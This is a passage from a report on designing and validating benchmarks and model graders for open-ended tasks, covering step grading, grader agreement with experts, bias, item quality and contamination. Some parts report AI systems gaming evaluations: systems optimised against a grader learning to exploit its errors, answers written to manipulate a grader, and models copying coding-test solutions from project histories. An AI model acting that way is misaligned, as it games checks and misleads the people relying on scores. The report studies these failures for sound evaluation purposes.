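Individual examiners can use this discretion, but a benchmark needs one rule for all answers. The rubric can state, for each criterion, whether the grader should apply the correct law or the answer's own earlier decision. In the Tillman example, the grader would judge steps 3 and 6 by the answer's own reading of "interested", and step 5 by the calendar. An answer that gave 31 August in step 5 would lose a point there, but not another for repeating the date in step 6.

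The builder also has to decide how much the original mistake should cost. The wrong reading in step 2 spares the system the hardest part of the question, which is whether a court can cut the words. A builder who thinks this makes the mistake serious can give step 2 more points, and the grader then deducts them once. (A defensible alternative is different, because the earlier decision isn't a mistake at all.)

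As of October 2026, Nagl had found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on follow-on errors. Such a test is easy to build from an answer that deserves 10 points. The builder makes a second version by changing an early decision worth 3 points and rewriting the later steps to fit it. A third version also adds a new mistake worth 1 point to a later step. If the rubric gives full credit for consistent later work, the original should score 10, the second version 7 and the third 6. A grader that gives the second version only 4 is probably penalising the same mistake twice, and one that gives the third version 7 has missed the new mistake.

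### How well models mark the steps of an agent's work

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as graders of AI agents that use tools such as search engines and command lines. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, producing 1,000 records with 8,509 steps in total. Human experts labelled each step +1 if it was correct and useful, −1 if wrong or harmful, and 0 if reasonable but of little effect. Following a valid link to a page that turns out to be missing gets a 0, because agents often have to explore.

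The experts also labelled later steps −1 if they depended on an uncorrected mistake, as in the last column of the table above. The opposite approach, judging later steps by the agent's own earlier decision, suits exams, because correct work after a mistake is still evidence of skill. A company that uses an agent gains little from careful work on the wrong customer's account, so the experts' rule suits that case better.

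Two experts labelled each record separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, before resolving their disagreements. They had seen labels suggested by three models, which could have influenced them. When a different group relabelled 100 records without these suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. The suggestions may have raised agreement a little but can't account for most of it.

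The best grader was Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it identified the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of records. The second measure is stricter because a single wrong label can make the result for a whole record wrong. For example, a grader that wrongly flags one step in a flawless ten-step record labels 90% of the steps correctly but gets the first-error result wrong.

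The results for this model, with and without extended reasoning, varied with the type of task:

| Tasks | Average steps | Steps labelled correctly, without reasoning | First error correct, without reasoning | First error correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from Wikipedia) | About 4 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| GAIA (harder research on the web) | About 7 | 73.8% | 53.2% | 65.2% |
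| BFCL (using software functions) | About 10 | 77.6% | 40.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service conversations) | About 14 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 63.6% |

Without reasoning, the model was 2.9 points less accurate at judging steps on GAIA than on HotpotQA, but 16.8 points less accurate at finding the first error. Fan and colleagues conclude that locating errors in long, complex tasks remains difficult, especially for smaller models. But GAIA's tasks are harder as well as longer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The τ²-Bench records are twice as long as GAIA's, yet the model found the first error in them slightly more often. With reasoning, its accuracy at finding the first error fell by only about 7 points from the shortest records to the longest.

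The graders also gave too many +1 labels, and they found neutral steps the hardest to recognise. A search may look pointless until the agent uses its result five steps later, so a grader should see the whole record before marking any step.

Ranking agents by their share of correct steps can also be misleading. The smallest of the five agents completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. For example, an agent that takes two good steps, makes a mistake and stops has 67% of its steps right, while one that takes four good steps, makes a mistake and continues with five more bad ones has 40%. A benchmark that compares agents should therefore report both the number of tasks each one completed and its share of correct steps.

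### Using step marks to choose between attempts

Step marks can help when a system makes several attempts and a grader has to pick one. Fan and colleagues had graders choose from eight attempts at each GAIA question. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode picked a correct answer 56.6% of the time when it chose by predicted outcome alone, and 64.2% when it used step marks to choose among the attempts predicted to succeed. All five graders did better with the combination.

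The evidence is more limited than the percentages make it look. They all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 53, so the test probably had 53 questions and the improvements ranged from one to eight of them. How the graders handled dependent steps made about as much difference. When they judged each step independently instead of carrying earlier mistakes forward, the 64.2% fell to 50.9%. Another grader also did worse, but a third did slightly better.

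### Mathematics as a comparison

Step grading is better established in mathematics, where correctness is clearer. Fan and colleagues describe ProcessBench as containing about 3,400 cases, based on competition-level problems, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. A mathematical error is usually a miscalculation or a faulty inference, so an expert can often find it by checking a step against the ones before it. Checking an agent's step may also require knowing what a website returned, what the user meant or which rules a company has set.

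Fan and colleagues consider open-ended tool use fundamentally harder to grade than mathematics. This is plausible because the two involve different kinds of error, but their experiment included no mathematical tasks, so it couldn't measure how much harder tool use is to grade. In legal and philosophical arguments, experts may also disagree about whether a step is wrong at all. A benchmark builder should measure how often experts agree on the first error before testing whether a model can find it.

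### Early mistakes that spread

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,100 records of agents working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot tasks. A model grader sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories, one of which was the accumulation of earlier errors. In a database example, an agent left deleted entries in an intermediate table, which inflated the figures in every later analysis that used the table.

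Planning errors were among the most common causes of failure. They often arose early, and later actions made them harder to undo. Success rates also tended to collapse beyond a certain task length instead of falling by the same amount with each added subtask.

The diagnosis depends heavily on the model grader, which the researchers checked against one person's labels on only 40 records. The grader and that person agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84, but two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other. The researchers also labelled failures after they happened, so the study can't show how many tasks would have succeeded without the early mistake. A builder can test this more directly by planting a mistake in the plan, letting the agent continue, and comparing the results with runs from a correct plan. The share of planted mistakes that the agent notices is also a useful score.

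The database example also shows the risk of judging later steps only by whether they are consistent with the agent's earlier decisions. Every later query might earn full marks even if every figure in the final report is wrong. If people will rely on the report, the benchmark should grade it too.

### Arguments that need every premise

Some arguments fail if a single premise is false. If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Errors compound in the same way in long tasks. A rubric that gives one point per premise would award 80% to an argument with one false premise, even though the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Capping the score when a necessary premise is false can prevent this.

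Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can mislead because premises are often correlated. If five premises are each 90% likely, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if they are either all true or all false, and 50% if no two can be false at once. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the first premise by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. Someone can also make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting its premises into smaller ones and giving each a 90% chance. Multiplying ten such probabilities as if the premises were independent gives 35%.

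A conclusion can also be true even if one of the arguments for it fails. If two independent arguments each have a 59% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 83%.

The Supreme Court's argument about the Tillman clause has two premises, that "interested" covers shareholdings and that a court can cut the words. Suppose the first is 90% likely, and a court that accepts it has an 80% chance of cutting the words. The chance of both is 72%. But there is also a 10% chance that "interested" doesn't cover shareholdings, in which case the clause isn't too wide and the employer can enforce it anyway. The employer's chance of winning is therefore 72% + 10% = 82%.

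Before writing the rubric, an expert should note which premises an argument needs together and which support the conclusion separately. For each premise, the expert can ask whether the conclusion would still stand without it. The rubric can then cap the score when a necessary premise fails, but deduct only the usual points when a separate line of support fails.

### When to mark the steps

Grading only the end result is enough when people can check it reliably, faulty reasoning rarely produces a correct result, and users care only about the result. In *FrontierScience*, Wang and colleagues graded 100 olympiad-style questions only on the final number, formula or short phrase. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on these and 25% on the research questions, which were graded with rubrics. The two sets contained different questions, so the gap doesn't show how much the grading method affected the scores.

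The choice of method affected which questions the benchmark included. The olympiad set has more physics and chemistry than biology because it is easier to write questions in those subjects whose final answer is a number or formula. A builder who requires final answers that can be checked may leave out much of the work the benchmark is supposed to cover.

Grading each step is worth the extra work when the verdict is easy to guess, when experts dispute it, or when users will rely on the reasoning. It also helps when nearly every system fails the whole task. Marking the first error is most useful to developers who want to know where a system starts to go wrong.

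Marking both the steps and the result on a sample of answers can reveal faults in the benchmark. The builder should read the answers that reach the right result but get low marks for their steps, since these may be lucky guesses or sound approaches that the rubric doesn't cover. If an answer gets high marks for its steps but has the wrong result, it may contain one error that changed the result, or the answer key may be wrong.

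## Using a model as the grader

Model graders are cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected 50,000 judgements from five language models for about $157. They also found that the ranking of the systems depended heavily on which model did the judging. A benchmark builder therefore has to test a model grader before relying on it:

1. Decide what the grader sees besides the answer, such as a rubric or a reference answer.
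2. Have experts grade a sample of answers first, without seeing the model's marks.
3. Compare the grader with one expert, and one expert with another, on the same answers.
4. Run the grader several times on the same answers to see how much its marks vary.
5. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings, and repeat the test if any of them changes.
6. Leave weights, caps and addition to ordinary code.

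### What the grader needs to see

Even a small model may grade well when given the right reference material. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) had two inexpensive models answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times, using whatever official answers and marking criteria the exam boards had published. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and those between graders 0.2%. Six configurations of more expensive models gave nearly the same marks.

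The 95.6% partly reflects the mix of questions. Lin pooled the answers to all 24, so when every system did badly on a hard question, the low marks counted as differences between answers. The 0.2% is more informative. It shows that the graders agreed, but not whether they were right, because no human marked the answers.

Lin also removed parts of the marking material for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference (the ICC was 0.880 before and 0.888 after). When Lin removed the official answer as well, the ICC fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7 percentage points on average. The graders still separated the answers to a maths question and a civics question as well as before, because they could work out the solutions themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread in marks between answers shrank by about two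 thirds. This fits the research Nagl cites, in which graders without a reference agreed with experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves.

Most of Lin's questions aren't open-ended in this report's sense. Sixteen of the 24 have an official answer, and many ask for a short answer or a drawing. On the long writing tasks, the six sets of answers got marks within 4 percentage points of each other, however detailed the rubric was. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart, and only human markers could settle which. The study is good evidence for using a cheap grader when most of the marks depend on an answer key, but weak evidence for using one when experts have to weigh one argument against another.

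Graders can also overlook a fact that decides the question. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, describe a pitch to investors for a company selling school tutoring in China. Three leading models gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its presentation, although a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind. When the researchers had each grader write down relevant knowledge before marking, two lowered their marks to 6.5 and 3.7, but the third still gave 9.9. An expert who knows of such a fact should write it into the rubric. If an item records two defensible readings, the grader should see both.

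### The whole rubric at once, or one criterion at a time

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared ways of giving a rubric to a model grader. They used four sets of answers that experts had already marked. The simplest method put the question, the answer and the whole rubric in one prompt. Other methods split the rubric into parts, had a model rewrite it, or searched automatically for a better prompt. GPT-4.1's average errors, as a percentage of the marking scale, were:

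| Answers graded | Whole rubric in one prompt | Rubric split into parts | Rubric rewritten by a model | Automatically optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Ordering DNA online | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single prompt was best or nearly best every time. It reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, the report's headline figure, but only relative to weaker baseline graders. The remaining errors ranged from 4% to 26% of the scale across the five models tested. In a small pilot with three people per test, GPT-4.1 did at least as well as non-experts on the essays and the biology questions.

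Those five models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. Splitting the rubric also helped some of the weaker ones. On the biology questions, which had up to 22 items to check, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26% to 16% when it judged one item at a time. A model wrote the smaller criteria for the essays and the harmful requests, so those results aren't evidence against asking separately about criteria that experts wrote.

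*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends one request per criterion, because a grader that sees all the criteria together may let its judgement of one affect the others. It also lets the grader reply that it can't assess a criterion. Adding five marked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on students' chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 of 819 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. A builder can try the prompt with and without examples on part of the expert-marked sample, then confirm the choice on the rest.

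### Comparing the grader with experts

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well language models respond to health questions. To check its model grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria and compared their verdicts with the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. Physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at rates in the same range.

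GPT-4.1's macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 of the answer-and-criterion pairs and got 0.707. Macro F1 suits this test because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the verdicts, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

Raw agreement and correlation can both make a model grader look better than it is. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model grader matched the researchers' verdicts on whether a description was accurate in 102 of 105 cases. But it passed every description, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate, so its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model graders and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27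 of those agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, after correcting for chance.

Model graders did less well in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. On 52 cases shared with the original, they agreed with physicians somewhat less than physicians agreed with each other, with a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 compared with 0.728.

Model graders and human experts have to be compared against the same kind of reference. Suppose that three experts and a model grader are each wrong on a random 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, but the grader agrees with the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time, because the majority is wrong less often than a single expert. Reporting 88% for the model and 82% for the experts would make the model look better than an expert, although they are equally accurate.

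Published comparisons often favour the model by measuring its agreement with the experts' majority but the experts' agreement with each other. In a legal benchmark described by Nagl, model graders had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three attorneys, while individual attorneys had a kappa of 0.64 with each other. The opposite mistake is to compare experts with labels they helped to set. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels but only 0.756 against each other, because their own verdicts had gone into those labels.

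*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared each of three physicians with a reference based on the other two's judgements. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided. The builder can compare the model with the same three references to see whether it does as well as the physician left out of each.

The sample should contain the kind of answers that the benchmark will grade, which for most benchmarks are answers written by models. In *BenGER* (2026), the grader's marks correlated at 0.76 with the average human mark on solutions written by people, but at 0.64 on a small sample of 15 solutions written by language models. The grader also failed a test of whether it could replace one of the human graders on those 15 solutions.

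A model grader that agrees with experts on one benchmark may not agree with them on another, so it needs to be checked against experts on each new benchmark. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found correlations between model graders and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

The sample also has to be large enough. If a grader agrees with an expert on 80% of 100 independent verdicts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 verdicts. Verdicts on the same answer aren't independent, so 40 answers with ten criteria each provide less evidence than 400 answers with one. Nagl adds that when several marks are defensible, the test should accept any of them. In one study, graders chosen for matching a single forced label performed up to 31% worse.

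### Why the ranking can be right when the marks are wrong

Song and colleagues had three leading models grade 32 systems on 100 writing tasks. They repeated the grading at 11 values of the setting that controls how random a model's output is, which gave 105,600 evaluations. The three graders ranked the systems almost identically by average mark, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On single answers, the correlation between graders was only 0.72 and the intraclass correlation was 0.67. No human marked the answers, so all three figures describe agreement between models.

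An invented example shows how this can happen. Two graders each mark four answers from two systems:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, first grader | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| System A, second grader | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| System B, first grader | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| System B, second grader | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The graders differ by three points on every answer, but both score A three points higher than B on average. The differences cancel in the averages because neither grader favours either system.

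Grading more answers makes it possible to detect smaller gaps between systems. If a grader's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, a system's average over 100 marks has a standard error of about 0.1. The grader will almost always rank two systems correctly if they are 1 point apart. If they are only 0.1 points apart, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14, and the grader ranks them in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

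The systems that Song and colleagues tested had average marks ranging from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, partly because eight of them were raw models not trained to follow instructions. Agreement on single answers was much lower for the best system, DeepSeek-R1, with an ICC of 0.38. A correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence that a grader can rank the top few systems correctly, which is usually what benchmark builders care about most.

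Han and Kim tested systems that were closer together. They had five models rejudge 4,000 comparisons that the public had voted on at Chatbot Arena. The comparisons involved nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Two of the graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordered only two pairs differently from the voters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each reversed six, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15. Agreement on single comparisons was low throughout, with a median kappa of 0.22.

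These results show that a grader's preferences can change a ranking, but not that the larger Claude models were worse graders. Each comparison had one vote from one member of the public, and the larger models may have given more weight to correctness than the voters did. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off. Collecting more verdicts from the same grader doesn't correct for its preferences. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, three of the five graders still didn't settle on the voters' preference for 26% to 70% of the pairs that had a clear winner.

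Changing the grader can change which system ranks first, even when graders agree on most of the ranking. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade three "deep research" systems. Both ranked Google's system first and OpenAI's second, but the gap was statistically significant with only one of the graders. An older grader in the original study had ranked OpenAI's system slightly ahead.

Agreement between graders may also come from habits they share. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders and three people rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models had an alpha of 0.41 with each other, while the people had only 0.09. The models' ratings correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. But people who agree so little form a very noisy reference. If 0.09 is treated as the reliability of one rater, even a perfect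 grader's expected correlation with the average of three would be only about 0.48. The low correlations are therefore partly due to noise in the human ratings, and the study is a better argument for improving those ratings than for rejecting the models.

### Length, position and family

Longer answers often get higher marks, but that alone doesn't prove that the grader is biased toward length. In Lin's study, the typical rank correlation between length and score within a question was 0.60 to 0.74. One model's answers were more than twice as long as the other's, yet the two models' average marks were almost the same (0.868 and 0.875 of the maximum). The longer answers to a given question probably covered more of what the rubric asked for.

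A more direct test is to pad an answer with text that adds nothing and see whether its score rises. If it does, a penalty for irrelevant material may help. Another option is to adjust scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports such an adjustment in HealthBench Professional, a 525-case successor to HealthBench based on clinicians' own questions. Some answers need to be long, so the builder should publish scores with and without the adjustment.

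To cancel any preference for the first answer, the builder can show the grader each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. In Han and Kim's study, the graders reached the same verdict in both orders for 79% to 89% of comparisons. Order can also affect grading on rubrics with several levels, so Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the order of the levels.

Some graders also favour systems from their own company. Han and Kim compared each grader's verdicts with the voters' for each company's systems. By this measure, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems over other companies' by 17, 13 and 19 percentage points respectively. But Haiku 4.5 marked its own company's systems down by 14 points, and Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's. Lin found no family preference when graders had a rubric, though that study included answers from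 only one model per family.

The safest choice is a grader from a company whose systems aren't in the test. If that isn't possible, the builder can use graders from several companies and publish the ranking from each. A panel of graders protects against choosing one bad grader but doesn't necessarily beat a good one. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five graders reversed the order of four pairs of systems, while the best single graders reversed two. Requiring two graders from different companies to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions. But Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same single mistake, so checking whether they agreed didn't reveal it.

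Model graders also tend to inflate scores. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the grader ranked the answers well, but its scores were too high by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This inflation matters mainly for benchmarks with a pass mark.

People can also write answers that manipulate a grader into awarding marks the answers don't deserve.

### Repeat runs, fixed versions and checks in code

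The same grader can give the same answer different marks on different runs. In Lin's study, 73% of repeated marks were identical. Han and Kim ran each grader three times on 500 comparisons, and the share with the same verdict every time ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on the grader. Repeat runs measure only consistency, so they supplement the comparison with experts.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) turns repeat runs into a test of the rubric and the grader together. A clinician picks the best and the worst of several notes about a patient and then writes a rubric. The grader scores both notes several times, and the researchers accept the rubric only if

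highest score of the worst note < lowest score of the best note

If the best note scores 70, 74 and 78 and the worst scores 52, 61 and 72, the rubric fails because the scores overlap, even though the averages are 12 points apart. Random variation can easily make a rubric fail this test, but passing is easy when the two notes differ greatly in quality. A builder who needs finer distinctions should also test the rubric on two answers that are closer in quality.

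Company updates can change how severely a model grades, by up to 133 points out of 1,000 in a case Nagl cites. If one system is graded before such an update and another after it, their scores can't be compared fairly. The builder should record the exact model version with every score and keep the expert-marked sample so that a replacement grader can be tested on it. If the company retires the old version, the builder can regrade the stored answers with the new one.

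Nagl recommends that the grader quote the passage that earns each point, and that a program check whether the quotation appears in the answer. If it doesn't, the grader has made a mistake, so the system should run the grader again or pass the answer to a person, without deducting points. The program can't check whether the passage deserves the point, because an answer may, for example, state a rule only to reject it.

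A model grader can also pass uncertain cases to experts, but this may not save much work. Nagl describes a calculus exam on which people had to grade about 70% of the items for the combined system to match human graders' accuracy.

### A grader trained on expert ratings

Expert ratings can also be used to train a grader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical and strategic arguments, to train Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model. The model learns to predict an expert's rating of an argument as a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. It gives each digit a probability, and the rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. Grading this way takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

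The researchers tested the grader on arguments they had kept out of training, using five different splits of the data. Its ranking error fell on all five, closing about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On one split, the original training reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.076, and training for four times as long reduced it to 0.053, so the main results probably understate what the method can do.

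Most of the improvement came from recognising weak arguments. Before training, the model rated 29% of the weak model-written arguments and 10% of the weak human-written ones at least 0.9 out of 1. After training, it rated none of them that highly. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the arguments, which makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to mark down the style of model-written text. The rewording may still have preserved other superficial clues.

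One person rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, so a grader trained on those ratings may learn that person's standard along with the general skill. A builder who trains a grader on a benchmark's ratings should test it on arguments that different experts have rated. The final test must also exclude the arguments used for training.

### When systems are optimised against the grader

A score becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to choose or train systems, because they select for the grader's errors as well as for quality. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers and submits the one the grader scores highest. If quality and the grader's error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 scores is about 1.77 standard deviations above average, or 2.5 points. On average, half of that gain is better quality and half is the grader's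 error, which an expert's mark would not include.

Training can do more damage than this, because it can teach a system to produce the errors. Song and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training a model on graders' preferences. Quality peaked after 400 training steps and then fell. When the graders had to set out relevant knowledge before judging, quality held up until step 1,200. The researchers call the experiment preliminary because they used one model and a subset of tasks, and had no human marks to confirm the change in quality.

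Changing the prompts alone can have a similar effect. Nagl and colleagues optimised prompts for answering law exam questions against a strict model grader, and the prompts overfitted to the way that grader marked answers. Prompts optimised against a lenient grader worked better when other models graded the answers.

The conceptual reasoning grader's developers haven't yet trained a system against it, but they expect that such a system would learn to exploit the grader instead of reasoning better. A benchmark builder can limit this problem by keeping the final grader and rubric private and giving system developers a different grader to work with. Experts should also periodically mark a fresh sample of the highest-scoring answers. If the grader's marks keep rising while the experts' marks don't, the systems are probably learning to exploit the grader.

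## Choosing varied questions and comparing systems fairly

A good grader can't make up for a narrow set of questions. If a legal benchmark covers only non-compete clauses, even a perfect score doesn't show how well a system handles leases. If two systems' scores are close, the difference may only reflect which questions happened to be in the test.

### Covering the domain

The builder first lists the kinds of task that people in the field do. MedHELM, a medical benchmark that Ismail and colleagues describe, uses a clinician-checked list of 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. A builder without such a list can start from a survey of occupations. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes scores for single professions, such as law or accounting, that weight each ability by how often real tasks in that profession require it.

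Suppose a builder wants 200 questions about contracts for small companies. Four activities (reviewing a clause, drafting one, advising on a dispute and preparing for a negotiation) and five types of contract make 20 combinations, with ten questions for each. Within each combination, the builder can draw at random from requests that lawyers have received, after removing confidential details, because experts who write whatever questions they like tend to choose puzzles that interest them. If some combinations are much more common in practice than others, the builder can give them more weight in the final score.

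The wording should vary too. One version of a question can change the names and the order of the facts, and another can mention which answer the client hopes for, without changing the right answer. A third can change a decisive fact so that the right answer changes too. In the Tillman example, the builder could redraft the clause so that a court can't delete the offending words without rewriting the rest. A system that still answers "delete the words and enforce the remainder" is probably relying on the famous case rather than the redrafted clause.

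### Keeping items private and replacing stale ones

Public questions tend to end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company gave up on this popular programming benchmark because of growing contamination, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Solutions can also leak in other ways. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

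A builder can publish a few sample items and keep the rest, and their rubrics, private. For its FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI shows models' full answers to only 10 public questions. But outsiders can't find faults in private items, so the builder should let a few independent experts inspect them.

Items also go stale as the world changes. A 2018 rubric that required the answer "void" for the Tillman clause was out of date by August 2019. If the builder replaces a fifth of the items each year, scores on the remaining items show whether a system has improved or the new questions are easier. New items can also reveal leaks. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) compares models' scores on an old public test with their scores on a newly written set of similar questions, called a retro-holdout. If a system does much worse on the new set, and the new questions are no harder, it has probably seen the old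 ones.

### Finding items that work against the test

The simplest index of an item's discrimination is the pass rate of strong systems minus that of weak ones, but it requires someone to decide which systems are strong. A more common measure avoids this by correlating systems' scores on the item with their scores on the rest of the test. Including the item in both scores would inflate the correlation.

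Suppose six systems answer the Tillman question, but the builder copied the key from the Court of Appeal's decision, which the Supreme Court later overturned:

| System | Score on the rest of the test | Verdict | Mark with the outdated key | Mark with the correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Enforceable | 0 | 1 |
| B | 80 | Enforceable | 0 | 1 |
| C | 70 | Void | 1 | 0 |
| D | 60 | Enforceable | 0 | 1 |
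| E | 50 | Void | 1 | 0 |
| F | 40 | Void | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the rest | | | −0.68 | +0.68 |

With the outdated key, weak systems score higher on the item than strong ones. Correcting the key reverses every mark and therefore the sign of the correlation.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used statistics of this kind to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. Experts read them and confirmed faults in up to 84% of a benchmark's selected questions. Many of the faults were in the grading. One program marked "$7.00" wrong because the answer key had "$7". In a safety test, a prompt in heavy slang referred to a woman as a "bird", and models that misunderstood it and wrote about actual birds got better marks.

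A few bad questions can change rankings a lot when the top systems have similar scores. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after another team revised the test.

The correlation is a reason to read an item, but not to delete it. With only six systems, a correlation of −0.68 could easily arise by chance. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but few builders of open-ended benchmarks can grade that many. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) presents a method for small numbers of models. It pairs each item with every other item and measures how well a curve that never falls predicts scores on one from scores on the other. Neither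 this method nor the correlation shows why an item looks odd. On an open-ended question, strong systems may be losing marks because they argue for a defensible alternative that the rubric doesn't cover.

A positive correlation also doesn't prove that an item is sound. If the strongest systems make the same mistake as the expert who wrote the answer key, the correlation will be high even though the key is wrong.

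### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty and discrimination of every item together with the ability of everyone who takes the test. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a system passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If a is 2, a system one unit below that level passes 12% of the time and one a unit above it passes 88% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the item barely separates the two. An item with a wrong key can have a negative a. (When a is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a system competing against an item.)

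The formula lets evaluators compare systems that answered different items, and choose items whose difficulty is close to the systems' ability. But it was designed for exams with thousands of varied candidates, and benchmarks have far fewer systems, many of them similar. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that benchmark data often violates the assumptions behind the standard estimates.

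The formula also assumes that each model has a single ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, instead gives each model several abilities and estimates how much each question depends on them. The data covered 100 openly available models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for, but it still found two main abilities, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety.

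Some benchmarks measured something other than their stated subject. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually group it with safety tests. Its scores correlated strongly with general reasoning (0.85) and almost not at all with safety (−0.06). One question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, also requires the model to keep track of who is who. Other benchmarks mixed questions that measure different things. HarmBench tests whether models go along with harmful requests. Results on most of its questions tracked safety, but results on those asking for copyrighted song lyrics tracked it much less.

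The models in the study all came out by March 2025, and a different set of benchmarks might have revealed different abilities. Ai2 also found that a plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models would rank on unseen questions. The method is also unreliable on small benchmarks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted statistical models with two or three abilities to 14 smaller benchmarks, and nearly all of the fits failed to produce stable estimates.

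With a hundred essay questions, a builder can calculate separate scores for each kind of task. If a system's marks for legal strategy follow its marks for clear writing almost exactly, the strategy rubric may be rewarding clear writing.

### An audit that found 30% of tasks broken

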